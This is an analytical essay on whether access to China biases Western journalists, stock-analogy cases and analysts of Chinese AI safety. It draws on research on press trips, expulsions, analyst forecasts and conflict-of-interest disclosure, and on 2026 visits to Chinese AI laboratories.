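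Sponsored press trips offer one test. In late 2019, journalism unions in 29 of 58 countries surveyed said journalists from their country had been on trips to China, the Taipei Times reported. *Sponsored Press Trips as an Avenue of Foreign Influence* (Carter, 2024) identified 16 trips for American journalists between 2011 and 2018, involving 47 outlets. A Hong Kong foundation usually organised them through an American lobbying firm, which had to report them to the US Justice Department. Participants typically spent two weeks meeting officials and business leaders.

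Carter used software to analyse more than 15,000 articles from outlets that had joined a trip, published in the three months before and after it. She compared them with more than 26,000 articles from outlets that missed that trip but joined another. This comparison is sensible because it leaves out newspapers that would refuse such an invitation on principle. After a trip, participating outlets depicted China's rise as less threatening. They wrote less about military rivalry and human rights and more about economic cooperation, and the change lasted about three months.

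This is the best available evidence that contact with Chinese hosts changes what Western media publish, but it has weaknesses. The result may depend on very few trips, because a before-and-after comparison needs exact dates and the lobbying firm gave them for only six of the 16 trips. The hosts also chose whom to invite, and may have favoured newspapers that were already planning more business coverage. A reporter who has just met a dozen executives will also naturally write about business. Carter suggests that journalists give too much weight to what they learned most recently, but says her data cannot establish the cause. The effect fades after three months, which fits her explanation better than fear of losing access, since a reporter who wants another visa would still want it after that.

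Expulsions provide the opposite test. In spring 2020 China expelled 19 journalists from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, about half of the three newspapers' reporters there, according to SCCEI's *Does Expelling Foreign Journalists Change News Coverage of China?*. If fear of losing access had been restraining these newspapers, their coverage might have become harsher after the expulsions. It might also have become softer, if editors wanted to keep their remaining access or if reporters working from abroad had to rely more on official statements.

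DeButts and Pan, in *Reporting after removal*, looked for both effects in more than 32,000 stories published between January 2019 and November 2021 by English-language outlets that had reporters in China. They measured each story's tone, the number of sources it cited, whether the government had prompted it, and how many stories each outlet ran. None of these measures differed significantly at the newspapers that lost reporters from what the other outlets' coverage predicted. They also found signs that the newspapers had reorganised their work to compensate for the loss.

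Lai (2025), in *Can autocratic power influence the media in democracies?*, studied the same expulsions but found that the American outlets China had targeted adopted a more positive tone than those it had not. The two studies may disagree because they compared the newspapers with different outlets or scored tone differently. Small differences in method could matter a great deal because the expulsions came in the first months of the pandemic, when every newspaper's coverage of China was changing quickly.

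Neither study found that the newspapers became harsher after some of their reporters were expelled. This is only slight evidence against the idea that fear had been holding them back, because each still had something to lose. About half of their reporters remained, and the newspapers presumably hoped to send others back.

### Stock analysts and company managers

Researchers can test the effect of access much more precisely in the stock market. Brokerages employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings and recommend buying, holding or selling their shares. The analysts want to talk to companies' managers, who know the most about upcoming earnings, and managers can stop returning the calls of an analyst who annoys them. The company announces its earnings a few weeks or months after the forecasts, and anyone can then check how accurate each one was.

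Terence Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, explained why an analyst who cares only about accuracy might still be too optimistic. If an analyst adds an amount *b* to an honest forecast to please a company's managers, the expected squared error is *b*² + *v*(*b*), where *v* is the variance that remains after the analyst has used all available information. If managers tell friendly analysts more, *v* falls as *b* rises. A little optimism adds almost nothing to *b*², so if it gains the analyst any useful information, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error includes some optimism.

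For example, suppose a candid analyst's forecasts have a variance of 25, so they typically miss by 5 cents a share. If adding one cent of optimism gets the analyst enough information to reduce the variance to 20, the expected squared error is 1 + 20 = 21, and the typical miss falls to about 4.6 cents. The flattering forecast is then more accurate than the candid one. A reader who knows about the extra cent can subtract it and reduce the typical miss to about 4.5 cents.

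Lim found that real forecasts fitted this account. Analysts were more optimistic where managers' information was most valuable, such as at companies with uncertain prospects. But other explanations fit too. Earlier evidence had shown that analysts were most optimistic about companies with unpredictable earnings, but when Eames and Glover (2003) controlled for the level of earnings in *Earnings Predictability and the Direction of Analysts' Earnings Forecast Errors*, the relationship disappeared.

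Stock analysts also tend to stop covering companies they think badly of, as McNichols and O'Brien (1997) found in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*. The remaining forecasts are too favourable on average, even if every analyst writes honestly. A China specialist who drops a discouraging subject similarly skews the literature towards favourable judgments.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival*, studied analysts who issued optimistic forecasts early in the year and low ones just before the earnings announcement. Managers like this pattern because early optimism supports the share price and the company can beat a low final forecast. These analysts made more accurate forecasts than their colleagues and were less likely to lose their jobs. The benefits were greater at companies where insiders were selling many shares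 and so had more reason to want a high price. They did not depend on whether the brokerage also did investment banking, so the wish to win banking fees cannot account for them.

Favourable recommendations also seem to have brought rewards. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, compared each analyst's accuracy with that of rivals before and after a new recommendation. Analysts who issued favourable recommendations improved more than those who issued unfavourable ones, which suggests that managers were giving them information that the critics did not get.

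In October 2000 an American rule called Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") restricted these private briefings. A company that gives important information to analysts or investors must now give it to the public too. Chen and Matsumoto found that favourable analysts had an advantage only before the rule. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that share prices moved 28% less in response to analysts' reports after the rule, which suggests that much of what analysts had been selling was private information from managers. The stock market was also falling at the time, and regulators soon restricted conflicts of interest in other ways, so the rule may not have caused the whole change.

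Managers still found ways to favour friendly analysts. William Mayew's *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) studied transcripts of the calls in which managers take questions after announcing results. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to be allowed to ask a question, and being negative reduced prestigious analysts' chances by less. If Chinese officials behave similarly, a famous professor can be candid with less risk of losing access than an assistant professor, though the Xinjiang bans fell on both.

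*Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 365 analysts, who still rated private communication with managers as more useful for their forecasts than companies' recent annual and quarterly reports. They also said that forecasts and recommendations well below the consensus often raised their credibility with investors, which gives analysts a reason to be harsh as well as a reason to flatter managers.

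These studies establish that some managers reward favourable analysts with access and that some analysts respond. They provide less evidence of how much of the optimism in a typical forecast comes from wanting access. The 28% drop measures the value of private information but gives little indication of how far analysts distorted their views to get it.

### How far the comparison with China holds

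A stock analyst shut out by one company can cover its competitors, but a China specialist shut out of China has no similar alternative. Companies also cannot detain their critics or send police to visit their relatives. In these respects, China specialists face greater pressure. But company managers read every report about their own shares, while most academic articles about Chinese local government probably never reach an official with power over visas.

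The reward for accuracy differs even more. Investors can rank stock analysts after every announcement and ignore those who are always too optimistic, but few people ever score a China specialist's judgments. No scheduled announcement settles whether Beijing is serious about a policy, and people may still disagree ten years later. Market discipline did not stop stock analysts from flattering managers, but it limited how wrong they could be, while a China specialist could keep flattering Beijing for much longer.

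Lim's argument also depends on access improving what the analyst knows. A week before the earnings announcement, a finance director has a good idea of the figures and little to gain by giving a friendly analyst a false number that everybody will soon be able to check. Mao and Zhou misled Snow about the largest famine of the century when he interviewed them. They may not have known the full truth themselves, because local officials had inflated their harvest reports. Ó Gráda thinks it plausible that the leadership was slow to grasp the scale of the disaster, though Mirsky did not believe that Zhou was so ignorant. When the host is lying or badly informed, an analyst who softens a judgment to keep access gives up candour for little reliable information.

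A rule like Regulation FD, which requires American companies to tell everyone what they tell a favoured analyst, could not solve the problem either, because no Western government can impose one on a Chinese ministry. Analysts can partly make up for this by publishing notes of what officials said, with names removed where necessary, so that readers without access can judge the same evidence.

### Whether disclosing a conflict protects readers

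A simpler proposal is that analysts tell readers what they stand to lose. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of such disclosures in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from an adviser who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers were paid for high estimates were told about this conflict of interest.

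Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added, and their estimates were less accurate than those of participants who didn't know. Cain and his colleagues proposed that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect their advice to be discounted, or because they feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

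Later experiments produced mixed results. In a different game, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found the result stated in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could punish advisers for misleading them. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could decline a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they had to disclose it.

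Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more obliged to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they heard about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. It is unlikely to affect someone reading a report alone, but it could affect an official whom a China specialist is briefing in person.

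Disclosure by China analysts is most useful when it is specific. Readers who know that a Chinese foundation paid for a trip and chose the factories can take that into account. A statement that the author hopes to get another visa applies to almost everyone in the field, so it doesn't help readers decide how much to discount the author's judgments. Carter could study press trips only because American law required lobbyists to report them. She wants Congress to strengthen that law, but she also recommends that news organisations refuse trips sponsored by foreign governments.

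## What analysts of Chinese AI safety depend on

Analysts of Chinese AI safety study what China's companies, scientists and regulators do to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. They need access less than most China specialists do. A historian shut out of an archive cannot read the files anywhere else, but anyone with enough computing power can download one of China's leading AI models and test whether it will help plan a cyberattack. Analysts go to China mainly to learn what companies do before they release a model and which rules officials take seriously, because documents and tests reveal much less about these.

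### What anyone can read or test from abroad

The Chinese government publishes its AI laws and technical standards, and Chinese laboratories publish many of their papers in English. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) monitors Chinese-language articles for English readers. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) covers ten weeks of news, including a Hangzhou court ruling on layoffs caused by AI and a state fund's talks to invest in the Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek.

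Outsiders can also use sources that companies did not write for them, such as job advertisements, which have to describe the skills a company needs. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* used advertisements from six companies to show that Chinese laboratories still rely on chips from the American company Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives. Western writers who toured the laboratories in spring 2026 reached much the same conclusion. One of them reported in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. The visitors learned more detail, but an analyst could have learned the main point without travelling.

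Many Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe their widespread adoption around the world. An analyst can ask such a model for help with something dangerous, record the answers and publish the method so that others can repeat the test, which makes claims about the model's safety easier to check than most claims about Chinese politics.

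However, outsiders can test ByteDance's leading model only through the company's own service, because the model is closed. Tests also cannot show whether a company looked for dangerous abilities before release, or what its managers would have done if they had found any. Paul Triolo, who writes on Chinese technology for the Asia Society in New York, faced this difficulty with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that evaluates models. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he notes that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see companies' unreleased models, or that its findings automatically influence regulators. The laboratory may have no such power, or the arrangements may be private, and Triolo would need somebody at the laboratory, a company or a ministry to tell him which.

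### What an analyst learns only from people

Alex Colville, who wrote about AI for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, gives an example in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. Before 2026 he had seen very little Chinese discussion of how to govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published opinions on agents only after his visit in the spring, but engineers he met had already been working on the problem for months. One said the main difficulty was stopping the company's agent from hacking websites, and that the team had written its own safety framework, partly using work by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Someone who followed only the regulations would have thought Chinese work on agent safety started later than it did.

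Interviews can also mislead. Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Asia Society's contributors, attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told him that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models. The same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering limiting exports of advanced models, after meetings with large technology firms. Graylin suggests that the laboratories had not yet heard about the plans, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrow. The leaders may also have known about the plans and preferred not to discuss them with a foreigner.

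Chinese contacts sometimes want a visitor to carry a message home. Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip sales make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power do less testing. They may be right, but they also want the chips. Graylin ranked the requests he heard by how often and how strongly people made them, and removing Chinese firms from American sanctions and export-control lists came first. These requests are better evidence of what Chinese companies want than of how much safety testing they would do with more chips.

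Analysts do not always have to be in China to talk to people there. Afra Wang, a writer who grew up in China, met an engineer working on open-source AI and then interviewed him in a three-hour call. In *Topology of "China AI"* she identifies him only as "H". This is ordinary source protection, but readers have to trust Wang's judgment of how much he knows.

### How much each organisation needs

The main producers of this research vary widely in what they could still do without visits or Chinese partners.

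| Producer | What it could do without contact | What it needs contact for |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Summarise policies, standards and papers in English | Its events, advice and joint work with Chinese laboratories |
| Carnegie Endowment | Interpret laws and official statements | Learning how officials and their advisers arrived at them |
| Safe AI Forum | Very little | Persuading Chinese and Western scientists to meet and agree on statements |
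| Asia Society | Follow company announcements and speeches | Conference visits, closed-door meetings and unnamed contacts |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Develop its own methods for detecting dangerous AI | Discussing them with Chinese researchers and officials |
| China Media Project | Read Chinese media and test models | Talking to company staff |
| Independent newsletters | Read papers and try out models | Getting to know engineers and describing their workplaces |

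Concordia AI is unusual because it is based in Beijing. China cannot keep it out by refusing a visa, but the organisation and its staff are subject to Chinese law. Western readers rely on it for English summaries of documents that they could in principle read themselves. If officials told it to stop working with foreigners, those readers would lose a convenient source, but the laws and papers would still be public.

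The Safe AI Forum is probably the most dependent on contact. It organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings that could not continue if the Chinese scientists stopped coming. Carnegie's researchers are less dependent because they can also study published rules. Colville credits two of them, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, with mapping a tension between the CAC, which enforces the Party's limits on content, and the ministries that promote the industry. Published rules contain traces of such disagreements, although someone who has spoken to the officials can interpret them with more confidence.

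### What they disclose

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, went on a joint trip with two other organisations in April 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) give the trip's dates and subject (loss of human control over AI) and the two forums where they spoke, one of them at Fudan University in Shanghai. They write that some of their most substantive conversations were in side meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry, but they do not name these people or say who paid for the trip.

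The three travellers wanted to find out whether there was a basis for structured dialogue with China, and concluded after six days that there was. They planned to continue at the Shanghai conference in July. Their conclusion may be correct, but they had met people who were willing to talk, and all three organisations wanted the talks to go on. A reader should allow for this interest even if no Chinese official pressured the travellers.

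The Asia Society's report identifies the contributors who went to Shanghai, and Triolo says he spoke on a panel there. His byline gives only his title of honorary fellow, which sounds unpaid. The introduction to a podcast from the same summer, *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, also describes him as a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. He evidently doesn't hide this post, but including it in the report would have helped readers, since an adviser to businesses may care about access for clients as well as for research.

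A better example is the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026), for which a reporter toured laboratories, companies and think tanks in Shanghai and Hangzhou with a group of foreign guests. Directly after quoting a manager at the payments company Ant Group, the article explains that Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, so readers learn about the connection where it matters. The secretary-general of one think tank told the reporter that Chinese policymaking "isn't a black box", and the think tank later reposted the article on its website.

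### The laboratory visit of April and May 2026

In the best-documented recent visit, which began at the end of April 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers spent nine days touring AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The Substack Artificial Intelligence Library (SAIL), a coalition of newsletter writers that sells companies a joint subscription, organised the trip. SAIL has sponsors but promises writers complete control over what they publish. Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL arranged the visit, which the journalist Jasmine Sun had suggested the year before.

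This was not a sponsored press trip of the kind Carter studied. But the fullest accounts leave out who paid for flights and hotels, a detail that would have been easy to include.

Besides Sun and Colville, the travellers included:

- Nathan Lambert, who trains AI models in the United States and writes the newsletter Interconnects, and his colleague Florian Brand;
- Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected;
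- Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China;
- Matt White, a technology executive at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software;
- Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, Kai Williams of Understanding AI and Hannah Petrovic of Exponential View.

Most of them published something within weeks. Brand wrote a travel blog about the atmosphere in the laboratories. Williams focused on the shortage of computing power. Petrovic tried to measure how efficiently Chinese companies use what they have, and her headline was that American controls had created their own toughest competition. Williams's headline supports the chip controls and Petrovic's counts against them, though both had been on the same tour.

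#### What the hosts wanted

Chinese companies had their own reasons for receiving the group. According to Colville, *The Beijing News* reported that the trip had shown international experts that China could make innovative breakthroughs. An anonymous source told the newspaper that Chinese engineers had more practical experience than the visitors, and that the exchange was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. The source hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt the models.

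Colville warned readers that his sources at each company were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The group usually met only a few people in each place. Some meetings took place in large conference rooms where the visitors felt like foreign dignitaries. These, he wrote, "were not the rooms for sensitive questions". He had wanted to know how closely the CAC supervises the laboratories. The closest he came to an answer was in a late-night conversation, where he heard that the regulator was leaving the industry fairly free for now, and he added "if this is true".

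In Interconnected, Xu likewise describes the conference rooms, along with lunches of Domino's Pizza and quick chats in hotel lobbies. He estimates the group spoke to researchers from about 85% of China's leading laboratories. Because so many conversations were private, he decided not to attribute most remarks to particular companies.

#### What visitors reported anyway

The hosts failed to keep the accounts flattering. At Moonshot AI, one of the most research-minded companies on the tour, technicians told the group that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence while the company had so little computing power. Colville published this and named the company. He also reported that engineers at Chinese companies write software with Claude Code, an American product blocked in China. *Mandate of AI* (Wang, 2026) describes the same habit.

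Colville's most telling exchange was with a respected Chinese policy expert, who had told a group in a conference room that Chinese safety researchers were worried because individuals, and no longer only companies, could now push frontier models forward. When Colville asked directly whether the expert was concerned about open-source AI, the expert paused briefly, said "no", and explained that open source helps poorer countries develop, which is close to the official position. Colville published both statements and the pause, so readers can judge which statement was sincere.

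White gives a warmer account in *Eight Days in China* (2026). He says that most major laboratories have safety researchers and that their work is genuine, though it mostly concerns content moderation, compliance and misuse. He found little discussion of existential risk. He also writes that open source is "in the DNA" of the laboratories. Colville heard the same phrase from a non-technical employee at one company and took it as an echo of the official line. White knew enough engineers to notice some dissent as well. One engineer told him that the company's commercial staff were quietly resisting how much the engineer's team gave away.

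The visitors even disagreed about working hours. White saw perhaps six engineers in one laboratory on a holiday weekend and concluded that Chinese researchers do not win by working longer, though he admitted that an empty office was imperfect evidence. Xu reported people working overtime through a national holiday and thought they probably slept on cots in the office hallway. Both may have described accurately what they saw, but they could not tell from a few hours in an office what was normal there.

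#### Five explanations of the same answer

Researchers at several companies told the visitors, in nearly the same terms, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive when AI could do their own jobs. They seldom wanted to discuss what it might do to society. The writers gave very different explanations for this.

| Writer | How the meetings felt | Why researchers said little about long-term risks |
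|---|---|---|
| Colville | Hosts were trying to impress | They were busy with the practical problems of current models |
| Xu | Some stiff, some relaxed | They thought it was the government's job, and had no way to influence policy |
| Wang | Open at some laboratories, guarded at others | The state decides such questions, and it is safer not to speculate in front of Westerners |
| Lambert | Warm and welcoming | At first he credited humility, later an upbringing that discourages such debates |
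| White | Candid and generous | Their institutions and regulators have other priorities |

The researchers meant what they said if Colville is right, but if Wang is right, some of them withheld their opinions about AI's dangers, and a visitor who took the answer literally would underestimate how much they worry. Wang's explanation deserves some weight because she knows the country best, but she did not report anyone admitting to withholding an opinion.

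These five accounts are not independent evidence that Chinese researchers care little about long-term risk, because the writers attended many of the same meetings and compared notes afterwards. Wang commented on Colville's draft, Lambert read Wang's, and Xu helped Colville remember a crucial conversation. Swapping drafts probably removed some mistakes, but the writers could not learn from it what Chinese researchers say when no foreigners are present.

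#### Fear, manners or a good show

Some omissions were deliberate. Xu suspected that a few laboratories were using smuggled chips, but the group did not raise this with its hosts because it had "no interest in being naughty guests". Wang refused to say which laboratories had been guarded. Neither omission looks much like self-censorship as defined here. Xu published his suspicion, so readers know about it, though not how the hosts would have responded. Wang may have been protecting people or being polite.

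Lambert made his article more critical after publishing it, the opposite of what we would expect if he were afraid. The first version of Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* attributed the researchers' silence on social questions to their "extreme humility". On 7 May he replaced this with the explanation that they had grown up in a system where people are not encouraged to debate how society should change, and he printed the deleted words in a note. His original wording was too kind because he knew little about China, as he freely admitted.

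He was no more flattering to a Chinese audience. In an interview that Huxiu published in July as *American AI Researcher Nathan Lambert's Trip to China* (2026), he called China a fast follower, said Chinese chips could not yet support large-scale training, and predicted that the American lead would grow over the following year. An analyst anxious about future invitations would probably have softened at least the prediction.

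However, people who speak candidly about some subjects may not do so about all of them. The Moonshot technicians had no reason to hide their low opinion of safety research, since they did not think it was embarrassing. Chips are a more sensitive subject. One founder told Wang that his company was required to buy Huawei's chips but did not use them, and she did not name him. Lambert found "no hints" that China's top leaders influenced technical decisions. Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only Lambert would not know that some purchases were compulsory.

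The evidence points much more to hosts selecting what visitors learn, and to caution among the Chinese interviewees, than to fear among the visitors. A reader commenting on Lambert's article, who said they worked at one of the laboratories, disputed his description of a friendly community. The commenter wrote that rivalry between the companies was real and that Lambert had perhaps missed it because "people did not want to show it to a visitor". Nobody can verify who wrote the comment, but a visitor could easily make the error it describes without being afraid.

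### Why this group may be more exposed

Analysts of Chinese AI have few people to talk to. Xu spent time with eleven laboratories, and if these were about 85% of the leading ones, there are only about thirteen in all. An analyst who offends three of them loses access to almost a quarter, whereas a political scientist turned away by one Chinese county can try many others. Sources are also harder to disguise in a small group. DeepSeek has only about 300 employees, according to White, and colleagues could often guess which of them had dinner with a foreign writer.

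Those employees have more to lose than they did a few years ago. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded by Chinese engineers, and White reports that the government placed exit bans on Manus executives. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin. As the state gets closer to these companies, an indiscreet remark to a foreigner could do more harm to the person who made it. An analyst who cares about that person may leave the remark out.

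Organisations that work with Chinese staff or co-authors face the same difficulty for longer. A writer on a nine-day tour can go home and publish, but Concordia AI's employees live in China. Many Western researchers' co-authors also live there, which exposes them to relational repression.

Organisations that exist to bring Chinese and Western scientists together have a further reason for restraint, because their mission depends on access. In the earlier example, the author valued access at 40 and withheld a passage once it added more than a 7.5% risk of losing that access. Such an organisation might value access at 300, and would then withhold the same passage at a risk of just over 1%. Its managers could honestly defend withholding it, because they believe the meetings reduce the danger from AI. The organisation could also lose access without China refusing anyone a visa, if Chinese scientists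 stopped accepting invitations.

Officials and companies can also reward friendly visitors. When the Shanghai conference opened in July, CCTV News's *How Three Global Guests See Chinese AI* (2026) presented White to Chinese viewers as an American who knew the industry better than many insiders. The state broadcaster mentioned his long blog post and quoted his amazement at the number of models released during his spring visit. White told CCTV that he had visited more than a hundred Chinese AI companies. His article openly describes years of friendship with Chinese laboratories and a "strong and cordial relationship" with DeepSeek. His job involves persuading such companies to contribute to shared software, so he would have reasons to stay on good terms with them even if he never wrote about China.

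### Why it may be less exposed

Most of these analysts could continue their work without access to China. Lambert builds models in the United States, and newsletter writers can keep reading papers and testing software. Even an unfriendly laboratory cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But a doctoral student who needs two years of interviews in one province could not do that research without access.

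Chinese companies also want the attention. A Moonshot researcher told Colville's group that without open source "no-one knows who we are", and Wang found that staff at almost every laboratory were quietly flattered by the visit. A company that hopes to sell abroad has reason to put up with an awkward paragraph from a writer with many foreign readers, whereas officials in a provincial archive gain nothing comparable by admitting a historian.

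Beijing encourages discussion of AI safety with foreigners, unlike discussion of Tibetan independence. Xi Jinping gave his first keynote speech at the Shanghai conference in 2026 and spoke about keeping AI safe. CCTV counted more than 1,500 guests. Triolo reports that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

But official approval covers only part of the subject. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese regulators apply it largely to the control of information. An analyst who studies how to keep humans in control of AI is working on something Xi has endorsed. One who tests how Chinese models answer questions about human rights is much closer to the old red lines, and one who investigates smuggled chips might fall under the counter-espionage law, whose wording on national security is vague.

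Colville works on both sides of this divide. He has tested how fully Chinese models answer questions about China's human rights record, and found that Moonshot's and Z.ai's answered more fully than Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. He was also about to join the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, where Alex Joske was an analyst when China barred him from entering in 2020. Colville's account was the most sceptical of the five. He may have had the least access left to protect, but his years of reading state media would explain the scepticism just as well.

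Some precautions do not affect what an analyst concludes. The podcaster Nathan Labenz left his Claude and ChatGPT accounts at home when he travelled to China for the 2026 conference, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Visas are a harder problem for independent writers, who often have neither a university host nor press accreditation. Those who enter as tourists to interview engineers also risk a ban under the September 2026 rules, even if they write favourably about their subjects.

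### Visa refusals and warnings

Colville, Xu, Wang, Lambert, and Kelly and his colleagues do not mention any visa refusal or official warning connected with their work. None of the bans and sanctions described in earlier sections was a punishment for research on AI safety. This is only weak evidence that such work is safe, because everyone who wrote about these trips had been let in. The surveys of China scholars did not report separate results for people who study AI, so they do not show how safe this work is. SAIL and the organisers of similar visits could help by publishing how many of the people they invited applied for a visa, how many received one in time, and how many decided not to go.

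## Whether AI analysts with access reach more favourable conclusions

In a July 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville criticised what he called an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. He thought Western researchers were coming to believe too readily that China worried about the same dangers they did. He named Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

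Carnegie's work on Chinese AI draws partly on fieldwork, and Sheehan and Singer had written a paper with two scientists who helped draft China's AI standards. Colville had lived in Beijing from 2019 to 2022, according to his biography at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), but had since worked from outside China. If access softens judgments, we would expect this kind of disagreement. But Colville called Singer's article well researched, and complained only that the search for common ground could blind people to the Party's political aims. He did not suggest that anyone feared losing access.

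### What analysts with Chinese contacts concluded

Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that Chinese scientists and officials were starting to share Western fears of catastrophic harm from AI, with the scientists voicing them first. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a large laboratory and has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that machines might improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence, and that this would end in catastrophe unless people took precautions. Two years later Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined Western colleagues in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction.

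Sheehan then looked for signs that the worry had reached the leadership. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a Party meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Because *anquan* can mean safety or security, Sheehan inferred its meaning from where the clause appeared in the document. It came after food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, and the document covered AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the leaders meant large threats to public safety, though he could not tell which ones.

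Anyone who reads Chinese can check this argument, because nearly all the evidence is public. Sheehan also gave reasons for doubt. An official explanation of the plenum mentioned jobs and privacy but none of the extreme risks, and Chinese companies published little safety research. China may have signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI risks, mainly to stay included in international talks on AI. He thought the leaders were at least as worried about falling behind the United States as about extreme risks.

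Singer (2025) was less guarded in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed a pledge to test their models for severe threats and to be open about the models' capabilities and limits. Singer found that some of the wording was identical to that of commitments mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. He saw a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in the two countries that safeguards were necessary.

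Singer noted that the Chinese pledge, unlike the Seoul commitments, did not centre on red lines (levels of danger that a model should not reach) and what a company would do if a model reached one. This may be because Beijing wanted to show that it was not holding back its AI industry. But Singer did not mention that Chinese regulators also use "safety" to mean political censorship, and this omission is the main reason Colville's criticism is persuasive.

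Concordia AI is closer to the Chinese state than either of them. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise in the talk *AI Policy in China*. Its 2026 annual report on AI safety in China, published in July, found that the spread of AI agents had shifted Chinese concern from what systems can say to what they can do, according to a column in Jewish World Review. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI also counted papers on frontier AI safety, which rose from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. The increase is good news about Chinese scientists, but it is weak evidence of what companies do before they release a model.

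Much of what Concordia AI publishes is less flattering. In 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, ran headlines saying that progress on loss of control had stagnated in the models it tests and that its risk scores had risen severalfold, and another on whether it was safe for China to release its best models openly. *AI Safety in China #23* reported that a revised cybersecurity law created no new legal requirements for AI, and that official guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. An organisation that wanted to exaggerate Beijing's concern could have presented both the law and the guidelines as breakthroughs.

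### What the more critical writers concluded

Colville based his critique on standards that China's internet regulator, the CAC, released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month, and guard against 31 kinds of risk, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. An organisation that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions that present advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity.

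Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to the standards, so Colville thought the standards were a fair guide to what the companies meant by safety. He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and wrote about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some, mixed with government-sponsored ones. When he asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had democratised at all.

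These tests are good evidence that political control shapes Chinese models. They aren't evidence either way about whether the developers also worry about losing control of those models, since a company can both censor a chatbot and test it for dangerous abilities. Colville conceded that some of the 31 risks match international concerns and that each company has its own internal benchmarks. He also slightly overstated Singer's claim. Singer had found a "strong similarity" between the texts of two pledges, which Colville presented as a similarity between how Chinese and foreign experts think.

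Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation, reached a conclusion like Colville's from newer evidence in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lee relies mainly on published speeches, rules and press reports, and writes that Chinese officials weigh speed against the Party's control of information and society, whereas Americans argue about speed and safety. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces that might use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest.

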